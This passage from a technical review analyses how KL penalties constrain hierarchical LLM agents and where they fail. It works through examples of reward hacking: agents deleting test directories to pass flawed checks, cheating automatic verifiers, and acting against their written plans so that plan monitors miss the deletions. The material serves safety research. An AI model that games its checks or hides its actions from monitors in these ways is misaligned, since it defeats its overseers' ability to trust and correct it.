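where V^H is the expected return after choosing a new sub-goal and V^L is the expected return after keeping the old one, o′. If the model switches with probability p, switching gets a credit of (1 − p)G and keeping gets −pG. With p = 0.2 and G = 0.5, these are 0.4 and −0.1.

HiPER uses a single KL term between the model and a reference model, with a weight of 0.01, rather than separate terms for planning and acting. The printed objective subtracts this term from a loss that training minimizes, which would reward divergence from the reference. The minus sign is probably a misprint, since Peng and colleagues describe the term as keeping the model close to the reference.

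The single KL term also covers the format. When the model keeps a sub-goal, it has to copy the old phrase word for word. Suppose the reference model copies it correctly 80 per cent of the time and the trained model always does. This adds 0.22 nats to the KL divergence per turn, or about 11 nats over a 50-turn episode. Raising the probability of one particular sub-goal from 1 to 90 per cent adds only 3.8 nats. The untrained model struggled with the format. At the smaller of two model sizes, its success rate was 8.3 per cent with an ordinary prompt and 2.9 per cent when the prompt asked for the three fields.

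The reference model's tendency to write "keep" serves as a default for termination. Peng and colleagues also subtract a small amount from the reward whenever the agent keeps its sub-goal, so that it doesn't keep the same one for a whole episode. In the soft options of Igl and colleagues, by contrast, the default penalized switching more than keeping.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER succeeded on 97.4 per cent of household tasks in the text-based environment ALFWorld and 83.3 per cent of tasks in the simulated shop WebShop, compared with 90.8 and 75.2 per cent for the best earlier method. A comparison on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model separates the effect of the three-field format from that of the credit assignment. PPO, a standard algorithm with a learned value estimate, reached 68.2 per cent with an ordinary prompt and 81.3 per cent with the three fields. HiPER's credit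 assignment raised this to 95.3 per cent. All the methods used the same KL weight, so these results don't show what the reference term contributed.

Separate penalties would be easy to add because HiPER already computes a probability ratio for each field. It could multiply each of the three parts of the KL by its own weight.

### STEP-HRL: demonstrations as an implicit default

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference model. In its method, STEP-HRL, one language model has three roles. As a planner, it writes the next subtask. As an actor, it chooses an action and states whether the subtask is complete. It also updates a short summary of progress after every action. The actor receives only the subtask, the summary and the latest observation, so its input stays short however long the episode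 lasts.

The three roles share their weights. Training changes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the original network. The original weights stay fixed, but the adapter can affect every output, so no level's behaviour is frozen, and training the planner can also change the actor.

The model first imitates expert demonstrations, to which the researchers added subtasks and progress summaries with the help of another language model. It then learns offline from a mixture of expert and self-generated trajectories, in a ratio of one to two. About a quarter of the self-generated trajectories are failures. For an input x and output y, this second stage minimizes

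−E[exp(A(x,y)/β) log π(y|x)],

where A is the advantage, the estimated value of y minus the value expected at x. The formula has no KL term, but it still has a default. Let μ(y|x) be the share of the training data for input x in which the output is y. The loss is a weighted form of imitation, and its minimum is

π(y|x) ∝ μ(y|x) exp(A(x,y)/β).

This is the closed form for the optimal policy, where μ is the default policy and β is the penalty weight. An output missing from the data therefore keeps zero probability in the exact solution.

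The regularization towards the data is strong. In ALFWorld, finishing a task or a subtask earns a reward of 1, so the values of two outputs should differ by at most about 1. With β = 0.95, the best setting the researchers tried, the odds between two outputs can shift by a factor of at most 2.9. An output that makes up 1 per cent of the data could rise to 2.8 per cent after training. This fits with Zhen and colleagues' finding that imitation alone outperformed earlier methods.

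Their test of different β values is close to an ablation of penalty strength. Values above and below 0.95 gave worse final performance. However, they list a single value for all three roles, so the test doesn't show whether planning and acting need different values.

### HERAKLES: a language model that directs a small controller

In *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025), the planning level has its own default policy and penalty weight. A 7-billion-parameter language model chooses sub-goals, and a separate network with about 2 million parameters carries them out. The agent plays a version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 17 goals that range from walking to a tree to collecting a diamond.

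The language model picks from a list of elementary actions and sub-goals. Another network estimates how likely the small controller is to achieve each sub-goal from the current position. The program lists the sub-goal with that probability, or with a small minimum probability if the estimate is lower. The list therefore tends to grow as the controller learns.

While the language model trains with a LoRA adapter, its loss includes the term

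β_KL KL(π^H‖π^H_original).

Carta and colleagues use the KL term to keep the planner from drifting too far from the original model and to help it stay flexible enough to use new skills.

The wording term from the previous section disappears here because each menu item has exactly one description. A default based on descriptions also handles new skills better than a default over numbered skills, which gives an unknown skill zero probability. Suppose the original model chooses "go to tree" 70 per cent of the time and "chop tree" 30 per cent. We then add "collect wood" to the menu, and the original model gives its description the same probability as "go to tree". After rescaling, the new skill has a default probability of 41 per cent, so always choosing it adds only 0.89 nats of KL divergence. The default over sub-goals therefore changes with the menu, even though the original model stays fixed.

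The controller's objective has no reference term. The controller starts untrained, so it has no earlier behaviour to preserve. It learns by the same kind of weighted imitation as STEP-HRL, but from the agent's recent trajectories instead of a fixed set of demonstrations. The implicit default therefore changes as the agent does, and small changes can build up, as they can with reference resets.

A reward fixes the meaning of each sub-goal. The controller receives the reward for "collect wood" only when the agent collects wood, so two skills can't simply swap names. The reward doesn't specify how the controller should achieve the sub-goal.

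The reference term also covers less of the agent's behaviour as training proceeds. During the first 10,000 high-level steps, the language model mostly chose elementary movements, which bypass the controller, and "go to tree", which it called about ten times per episode. By 25,000 steps, it often made a single call to "collect wood" and left the rest to the controller. The penalty on the planner then applied to far fewer decisions, and the controller, which has no reference model, chose most of the movements.

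HERAKLES reached a score of 39.1 after 250,000 steps in the game. The language model alone, restricted to elementary actions, scored 23.6, and the best of the other hierarchical methods scored 27.6. The score is a kind of geometric mean over the 17 goals, so success on difficult goals counts heavily. The learned skills also helped with repetition, and the agent collected four pieces of wood in 91 per cent of attempts, compared with 7 per cent for the language model alone. These comparisons don't vary the KL penalty, so they can't separate its effect from that of the skills.

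### VAGEN: rewards for turns, penalties for tokens

*VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a 3-billion-parameter model that chooses actions based on images. Before each action, the model describes the current state of the world, reasons about what to do and predicts the next state. One network generates all of this text, but training assigns credit at two levels.

The first calculation uses the rewards for whole turns to find an advantage for each turn. A turn's reward has three parts: success at the task, correct formatting, and the accuracy of the description and prediction. Another language model helps judge the accuracy.

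The second calculation covers the tokens within a turn, where each token's only reward is its KL penalty. The program assigns the turn's advantage to the last token, then works backwards, combining this advantage with the penalties on the tokens in between.

VAGEN's turn-level rewards contain no KL term, so a penalty in one turn has limited influence on choices made in earlier turns. Suppose the agent chooses a plan in its first turn that will require 3 nats of divergence in each of the next four turns. If training subtracted every token's penalty from the return, with a weight of 0.02, the plan's return would fall by 0.24. VAGEN omits this reduction when calculating the first turn's reward, although the two levels share a value network that might pass on some of the effect. The penalty therefore discourages unusual wording within a turn more directly than it discourages plans that lead to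 unusual behaviour later.

The previous section showed that the best policy keeps the reference model's wording if wording doesn't affect reward. Here it does, because the agents are rewarded for accurate descriptions. During training, their varied descriptions turned into short, repetitive templates, and some agents learned generic statements that satisfied the judge without showing much understanding of the scene. The token penalty evidently wasn't enough to prevent this.

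The full method averaged 0.82 over five kinds of task, compared with 0.76 for a version without the accuracy reward and the two-level credit. The untrained model scored 0.21. A method that gave every token in a turn the same advantage scored 0.55, so turn-level credit alone wasn't enough to match the full method in these tasks.

Wang and colleagues also tested standard PPO, which trained on observations as if the model had written them, and it scored only 0.26. The experiment concerns the main training loss, not the KL penalty, but it supports the same rule, that training should leave out tokens from the environment.

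### With and without a fixed reference

| System | Who plans and who acts | Where the reference term falls |
|---|---|---|
| HiPER | One language model does both | The whole output, with one weight |
| STEP-HRL | One language model does both | No reference model, but the training data act as a default |
| HERAKLES | A language model plans and a small network acts | The choice of sub-goal only |
| VAGEN | One vision-language model does both | Each token, with credit limited mainly to its own turn |

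HiPER and STEP-HRL both report results on ALFWorld, but little can be learned about the reference term by comparing them. STEP-HRL, which has no reference model, succeeded on 97.8 per cent of unseen tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model, close to HiPER's 97.4 per cent. But STEP-HRL learned from expert demonstrations, while HiPER learned by practising, and the two started from different language models. The results show only that an agent can do well on these tasks with or without an explicit reference. Fan and colleagues came closer to a direct test by comparing two reference policies in computer-use experiments, but they did only one training run for each.

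Success rates also can't show which old behaviours survived. An agent that learned to open every drawer while looking for a cup could score 100 per cent. To find out which behaviours a reference term preserves, researchers would have to measure behaviour that the reward doesn't cover.

### Latent actions with a frozen text generator

A planner can set sub-goals in words, which are easy to read, or choose a code with no obvious meaning. In a latent-action language model, a small policy picks the code, and a text generator produces the output from the code and the history. Developers can train the generator much like the decoder in SPiRL, with text in place of movements. Reinforcement learning then trains only the policy that picks the code.

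If the policy and the default use the same frozen generator, the KL over outputs is at most the KL over codes, as with any shared low-level policy. The policy can't change the wording that follows a given code, so a penalty on codes affects only the planning level.

A frozen generator limits divergence from the default even without a penalty. If there are 64 codes and the default chooses each equally often, the policy can make an output at most 64 times as likely as it is under the default. The KL per choice of code is therefore at most log 64, or 4.16 nats.

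Harmful changes are still possible within that limit. If the default deletes a directory in 1 per cent of outputs, a policy that always chooses the worst code could delete one in up to 64 per cent. The limit also grows with the number of codes the policy chooses. It is 4.16 nats per turn with one code, but 832 nats with a new code for each of 200 tokens, which hardly restricts the agent. Continuous codes have no such general limit, because the policy can choose values far from any the generator was trained on.

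The effect of changing codes also depends on what the codes represent. If they determine only the tone of the text, every code may lead to the same 1 per cent of deletions. If they determine the plan, the policy can change its tool use a great deal while the wording for each plan stays the same. Removing the KL penalty makes it easier for the policy to use codes that the default rarely chooses, which can help it find new plans, but it also removes the only pressure to keep the old mix of plans.

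### An experiment on where to place the penalty

Of the four systems, only HERAKLES gives its planner a separate penalty, and its main experiments don't compare this with a penalty elsewhere. Such a comparison would need an agent that writes a plan, then a tool call, then an explanation. With that order, the training program can compute the KL for each part directly from the token probabilities. The program should remove the explanations from later prompts so that their wording can't influence later tool calls.

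The deletion example shows what to expect. The reference model is the one from the previous section, which plans to delete the directory 1 per cent of the time and almost never deletes it without such a plan. Deletion earns 0.136 more than the alternative, and the basic penalty weight is 0.02. The table gives the optimal policy when one part of the output has a weight of 0.147 instead:

| Part with the heavier weight | Chance of deletion | Share of deletions that follow a plan to list files | Total KL (nats) |
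|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 3.82 |
| Plan | 10% | 77% | 0.47 |
| Tool call, given the plan | 90% | Below 0.01% | 3.82 |
| Explanation | 90% | 1% | 3.82 |
| Tool call, averaged over all plans | 2.5% | 1% | 0.01 |

A heavier penalty on the explanation doesn't prevent deletions, because the agent gains nothing by changing its explanation. A heavier penalty on the tool call given the plan also fails, because the agent can change its plan first. Penalizing the plan prevents most deletions, but those that remain usually contradict the agent's written plan, so anyone monitoring the plans would miss about three quarters of them. Penalizing the tool call averaged over all plans is most effective.

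These predictions assume the agent reaches the exact optimum. In practice, a trained agent might not find every way around a penalty. The comparison in the table is also confounded, because the policies with fewer deletions have a lower total KL. They might delete less because training has changed them less.

Researchers could remove this difference by holding the total KL constant. Each version of the agent would keep its own ratio of weights, such as seven to one in favour of the plan. For each version, the program would then scale all the weights by one factor, adjusting that factor until the total KL reached a target shared by all versions.

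The agent would also need useful things to learn, such as when to call a new search tool. If deletion were the only behavior that could change, agents with the same total KL would delete about equally often. If other behaviors could change too, one agent could reach that total by searching better and another by deleting more.

The researchers could build a flaw into the reward that encourages unwanted tool use. For example, an automatic check might count a task as complete when the directory with the failing tests is gone. On new tasks, they would then count deletions, useful tool calls, completed tasks and calls that contradict the plan. For comparison, they would also test versions with no penalty and versions with equal weights.

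The test would need about 2,300 situations per version to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a deletion rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Each version would also need several training runs. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, PPO's success rate on one type of household task had a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points across three runs, which could easily hide the effect of moving a penalty.

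## Harmful outcomes that a penalty on choices can miss

An agent can do lasting damage through many small changes in behaviour that each add little to the KL penalty. The penalty still limits the damage, but how tightly depends on the total divergence over an episode and how often the default policy already causes the same damage.

### A limit for every event

Let E be any event that either happens or doesn't during an episode, such as the delivery robot falling down the stairs. It has probability p under the policy and q under the default. Recording only whether E happened discards everything else about the trajectory, so by the data-processing inequality

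p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ KL(π(τ)‖π0(τ)).

The left-hand side is a divergence between two distributions with two outcomes each, and the right-hand side is the undiscounted total for the episode. If that total is 1 nat, the coding agent's deletions could rise from 1 to about 36 per cent, as before, and a one-in-a-million event could rise to at most 9.5 per cent. If the total is 0.01 nats, the one-in-a-million event can rise only to 0.16 per cent. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly concludes that outputs that fool an automatic checker stay rare under a KL limit when the reference model seldom produces them and the limit is small.

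Typical penalty weights allow much more than 1 nat. With a frozen default, the optimal policy's total KL is at most the gain in reward divided by the weight. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a weight of 0.02, this bound is 50 nats. An event could then become certain even if its default probability were as low as about 2 in 10²².

### Small changes over long episodes

Suppose that at each step the default policy takes an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, with probability 0.001. The trained policy takes it with probability 0.01. The divergence per step is

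0.01 log(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 log(0.99/0.999) = 0.0141 nats.

The episode lasts at most 300 steps and ends early if the action occurs. Under the trained policy it lasts 95 steps on average, so the total is about 1.34 nats. The table shows how the same change of behaviour adds up over episodes of different lengths:

| Maximum number of steps | Chance of the action under the default | Chance under the policy | Total KL (nats) |
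|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 0.13 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 0.89 |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | 1.34 |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 1.41 |

The total stays below 1.41 nats however long the episode lasts, because the divergence stops growing once the action has occurred. At a weight of 0.02, a divergence of 1.34 nats reduces the return by 0.027. A careless policy therefore has a higher penalized return than the default if carelessness raises the average reward by more than 0.027.

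Part of the problem is the default policy, which deletes the database in 26 per cent of 300-step episodes. A policy that copied it exactly would delete the database just as often and incur no penalty. If the default deleted the database only once in a million steps, a policy that did so in 95 per cent of episodes would have a KL divergence from the default of at least 7.5 nats, but a divergence of 7.5 nats reduces the return by only 0.15.

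Moving the penalty to the agent's plans makes this example worse. If the agent writes the same plans as before but carries them out less carefully, the plan KL is zero, so there is no penalty. The plan KL is only one term of the joint KL, so a limit on it allows every policy that the same limit on the joint KL allows, and others too.

A penalty on plans can help when the damage comes from the choice of plan and developers weight that choice more heavily. Suppose the default policy picks a hasty plan in one episode out of ten, and only this plan carries the 1 per cent risk per step. An agent that always chooses it adds 2.30 nats of KL divergence at a single decision. Developers can penalize that decision heavily without restricting how the agent works under its other plans.

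### Penalizing the states an agent reaches

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes penalizing changes in state occupancy, the share of time a policy spends in each state. The paper's version usually counts pairs of states and actions and gives later steps less weight.

Suppose the agent in the last example keeps working for all 300 steps, even after the database is deleted. The database is missing 14 per cent of the time under the default policy and 68 per cent under the trained policy. The divergence between these shares is 0.79 nats, while the action KL averages 0.0045 nats per step. This difference matters because Laidlaw and colleagues average both rewards and penalties over time. The agent can collect extra reward at every step after the deletion, but its action choices diverge from the default's only before it.

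When the action KL is summed over the episode instead of averaged, the occupancy KL can't exceed it, because the state at one random moment is only part of a trajectory. A larger weight on the action KL would also make up the difference in this example, but it would apply equally to harmless action changes that lead to familiar states.

The argument for occupancy penalties starts from the proxy reward, the imperfect reward that training uses in place of the designers' true aim. Designers usually choose a proxy because it goes along with the true reward in ordinary situations. Let r be the correlation between the two over the states and actions that the default visits, and let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards there. Let Δ and Δ̃ be the policy's average gains over the default in true and proxy reward. Then

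Δ/σ ≥ (1/r) [ Δ̃/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

The χ² divergence is the sum over states and actions of (μ − μ0)²/μ0, where μ and μ0 are the occupancies of the policy and the default. The proof standardizes the proxy and true rewards and subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy, where r is their correlation under the default. The remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the default. Changing the occupancy from μ0 to μ shifts the remainder's mean by at most √(1 − r²) times √χ².

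If r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation when χ² is 1, but could fall by as much as a quarter of a standard deviation when χ² is 4. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where a better policy exists but the bound never guarantees an improvement. Setting the penalty weight from the formula requires r, which developers can't measure without knowing the true reward.

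No such bound holds for action penalties. For any standard divergence between action distributions, and any increasing function of it, the researchers construct an environment where a policy raises the penalized proxy but lowers the true reward. The construction resembles the database example. The policy leaves a good state for a permanently bad one at twice the default's rate. As both rates shrink and future rewards are discounted less, the average action penalty approaches zero, but the extra time the policy spends in the bad state does not.

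### What occupancy penalties achieved

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in four simulated environments:

- In traffic control, the proxy was average speed and the true aim was short journeys. Without a penalty, a car learned to block a slip road so that traffic on the motorway could flow freely.
- In pandemic control, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions.
- In glucose control, the proxy emphasized the cost of insulin over the patient's health.
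- In a small grid world, a robot had to water tomatoes, but it could also stand in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes appeared watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The two occupancy rows are for penalties on states and actions together.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
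| Default policy alone | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Glucose control gives the clearest evidence for penalizing occupancy. Slightly smaller insulin doses at each step are a small change in actions, but together they push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In traffic control, action penalties did nearly as well as occupancy penalties, and better than a χ² penalty on states alone, which scored −2.18. The researchers chose the weight that gave each method the highest true reward, so the table shows what each could achieve with ideal tuning.

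Occupancy penalties are also harder to compute. An extra network must learn to distinguish the policy's states from the default's, and its output estimates the log-ratio between their occupancies. Each round of training needs fresh runs of both policies. To keep training stable, the researchers limited the size of the penalty and discarded extreme values when estimating χ².

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports less favourable results. The researchers compared three policies in each of four grid worlds: a safe default, one trained on the true reward, and one that had learned to exploit the proxy reward. They tested whether any penalty weight would rank the policy trained on the true reward first. Suppose the three policies earn proxy rewards of 10, 12 and 20, with divergences from the default of 0, 1 and 2. No weight would then rank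 the second policy first, because the weight would have to be below 2 for it to beat the default and above 8 for it to beat the third.

With an occupancy KL, one type of policy had a suitable weight in all ten runs in one grid world and in no runs in the other three. A second type had suitable weights in four of ten runs in one world, five of ten in another, and none in the other two, which included tomato watering. The test ranks only three policies, and the optimum of the penalized objective might not be one of them. Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato experiment was also easier in one respect, because their default was a policy trained on the true reward with 10 per cent random actions added, so a clearly better policy was close to it.

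For text generation, the two kinds of KL penalty are identical. Laidlaw and colleagues showed that the occupancy KL equals the discounted sum of the token KLs, because each text can arise from only one sequence of tokens. They expect the penalties to differ for agents that use tools, but that depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, including tool results, the tools' probabilities cancel as before and the equality still holds. The penalties differ only if the state describes the world outside the transcript, such as which files exist.

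If each sub-goal specifies a state to reach, a penalty on sub-goals can also discourage some harmful outcomes, because choosing an unusual state adds to the penalty. The penalty doesn't cover the states the agent passes through on the way, or damage it leaves behind.

### A default that imitates a trusted agent

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an agent that stays close to a default policy trained to imitate trustworthy people also stays close to the people themselves. A language model's reference model is partly such a default, because it learned to predict text that people wrote.

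A policy can have a finite KL divergence from an imitator and still do things that the trusted robot being imitated never does. Suppose the trusted robot never enters the server room, and an imitator trained on 1,000 of its deliveries gives entering a probability of one in a thousand. The trusted robot's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitator has learned well. A policy that always enters the room has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the trusted robot. The imitator hasn't seen enough deliveries to rule out entering, and a large enough reward can make a policy regularized toward it more likely to enter.

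The main theorem applies this to an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the trusted agent's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the data so far, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened and then pursues maximum reward. Both fit the data equally well. If the second program is n bits longer, its weight is at least 2⁻ⁿ times that of the first. An agent can therefore imitate until the event occurs and pursue reward afterwards, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most n log 2 nats, or 13.9 nats for 20 extra bits.

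The penalty doesn't depend on how long the agent pursues reward. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events unseen, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. The danger follows only if policies with nearly maximum reward are harmful and the agent can find one. No real system can run the ideal imitator, so how well the theorem applies to language models is an empirical question.

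In one experiment, a language model based on Mixtral played a teacher, and the original Mixtral model played the student. The teacher earned more reward when the student's replies had a more positive tone. The researchers built the teacher's policy so that its total KL divergence from the original model could not exceed 10 or 20 nats in a 256-token episode.

When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the original model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the tone classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 per reply. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After those, the original model also predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern added little divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, it fell silent less reliably.

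The researchers used GPT-3.5 to compare pairs of transcripts, and it chose the original model over the 10-nat teacher 85 per cent of the time and over the 20-nat teacher 89 per cent. When they lengthened the episodes but kept the total KL the same, silence was about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average KL per token fell. They conclude that developers should monitor the total KL.

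The experiment shows that a modest total KL can be enough for a lasting change to a simple behaviour. It doesn't show that the people behind the training data would never act this way. The researchers consider it implausible that one in 22,000 real conversations has such a silent teacher, but they didn't measure this. They also did only three training runs with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it had learned too little.

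A learned default over plans has the same weakness, probably to a greater degree. An imitator trained on 1,000 episodes of 300 steps has 300,000 examples of actions but only 1,000 of plans. If it assigns a probability of about 1/n to an option that doesn't appear in its n examples, an unseen plan adds 6.9 nats to the penalty once, however long the plan runs, while an unseen action adds 12.6 nats every time it is taken. People could instead approve a list of plans and give all others zero probability, but this wouldn't restrict how the agent carries out the approved plans.

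Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, which keeps a set of plausible explanations and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one explanation assigns 0.9 to turning right and 0.1 to turning left, and another assigns 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator turns right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks a person for help. As long as the set includes the true explanation, the divergence from this imitator is at least as large as the divergence from the trusted agent, and the imitator gives zero probability to any action the trusted agent would never take. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and the researchers haven't tested one.

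### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

A small KL can also fail to limit the proxy reward itself. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. If the default's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target for the average proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit.

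Such a policy raises the probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t and otherwise behaves like the default. This adds roughly c or more to the average reward. For c = 10, the table compares a heavy tail, where the default exceeds t with probability t⁻³, with an exponential tail, where the probability is e⁻ᵗ:

| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL with the heavy tail (nats) | KL with the exponential tail (nats) |
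|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the true value isn't heavy-tailed, its average stays close to its average under the default policy as the KL approaches zero. The agent earns an enormous proxy reward but does no better than the default. This isn't active harm, and the theorem shows only that such policies exist, so training might not find them.

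This failure can't occur when rewards are bounded, such as when an agent gets 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent, neither has a heavy tail, and the true value has no upper limit. They doubt that independence holds in practice, because outputs that exploit a reward model may also be bad in other ways.

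Two reward models for language showed little sign of heavy tails. For one model, a search for high-scoring text found text that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But this text was so unlikely that producing it 1 per cent of the time would add 13.35 nats to the KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out more extreme scores.

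The theorem applies to any distribution, including one over states, so replacing an action KL with an occupancy KL doesn't remove the problem. A χ² penalty removes it if the rewards have finite variance, because the average reward can then rise by at most the standard deviation of the rewards times √χ².

If the text generator is frozen and there are 64 equally likely codes, as in the earlier example, the average reward can rise by at most a factor of 64, even without a penalty, provided rewards are never negative. If the generator can still learn and the penalty covers only the codes, training can push the generator toward outputs with extreme errors without increasing the penalty.

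### The case for KL penalties

Despite these failures, the penalty can still help. In Laidlaw and colleagues' text experiments, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The default scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81. A χ² penalty raised it slightly more, to 16.94, and gave more consistent results. In a separate comparison with the default's answers, the answers from one of the five KL runs won only 12 per cent of the time, while those from every χ² run won at least 52 per cent.

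*iADD* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for image-generation models. A KL penalty made training more robust against exploitation of the reward, but the paper's method achieved a better balance of reward and variety without the penalty.

Cohen and colleagues also find that KL has an advantage over total variation distance. A total variation limit of 0.1 lets the policy take a forbidden action 10 per cent of the time, even if a perfectly trustworthy default never takes it, whereas any finite KL limit keeps the action's probability at zero. They also prove that under a total variation limit, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximize reward, which are the actions that concern them.

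*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) defends the penalty by treating control as inference, with the default policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The quality of the resulting policy therefore depends on both. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes this point more practically, arguing that a penalty needs either a good default policy or a good proxy reward to come near the best true reward.

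*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves a more specific guarantee for tasks where an automatic check gives full marks to both correct answers and answers that cheat. Both earn the same reward, so on each question the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio of correct answers to cheating ones. Suppose the reference model answers correctly 20 per cent of the time, cheats 1 per cent of the time and otherwise fails. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the optimal policy almost always passes the check and cheats 4.8 per cent of the time. On a harder question, where the reference model still cheats 1 per cent of the time but is correct only 0.1 per cent, the optimal policy cheats about 90 per cent of the time.

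This guarantee requires a penalty on the whole output. If the penalty covers only the plan, a correct answer and a cheating answer that follow the same plan get the same penalized return. The optimum then no longer fixes the ratio of their probabilities, and an agent that always cheats under that plan gets the same penalized return as one that never cheats.
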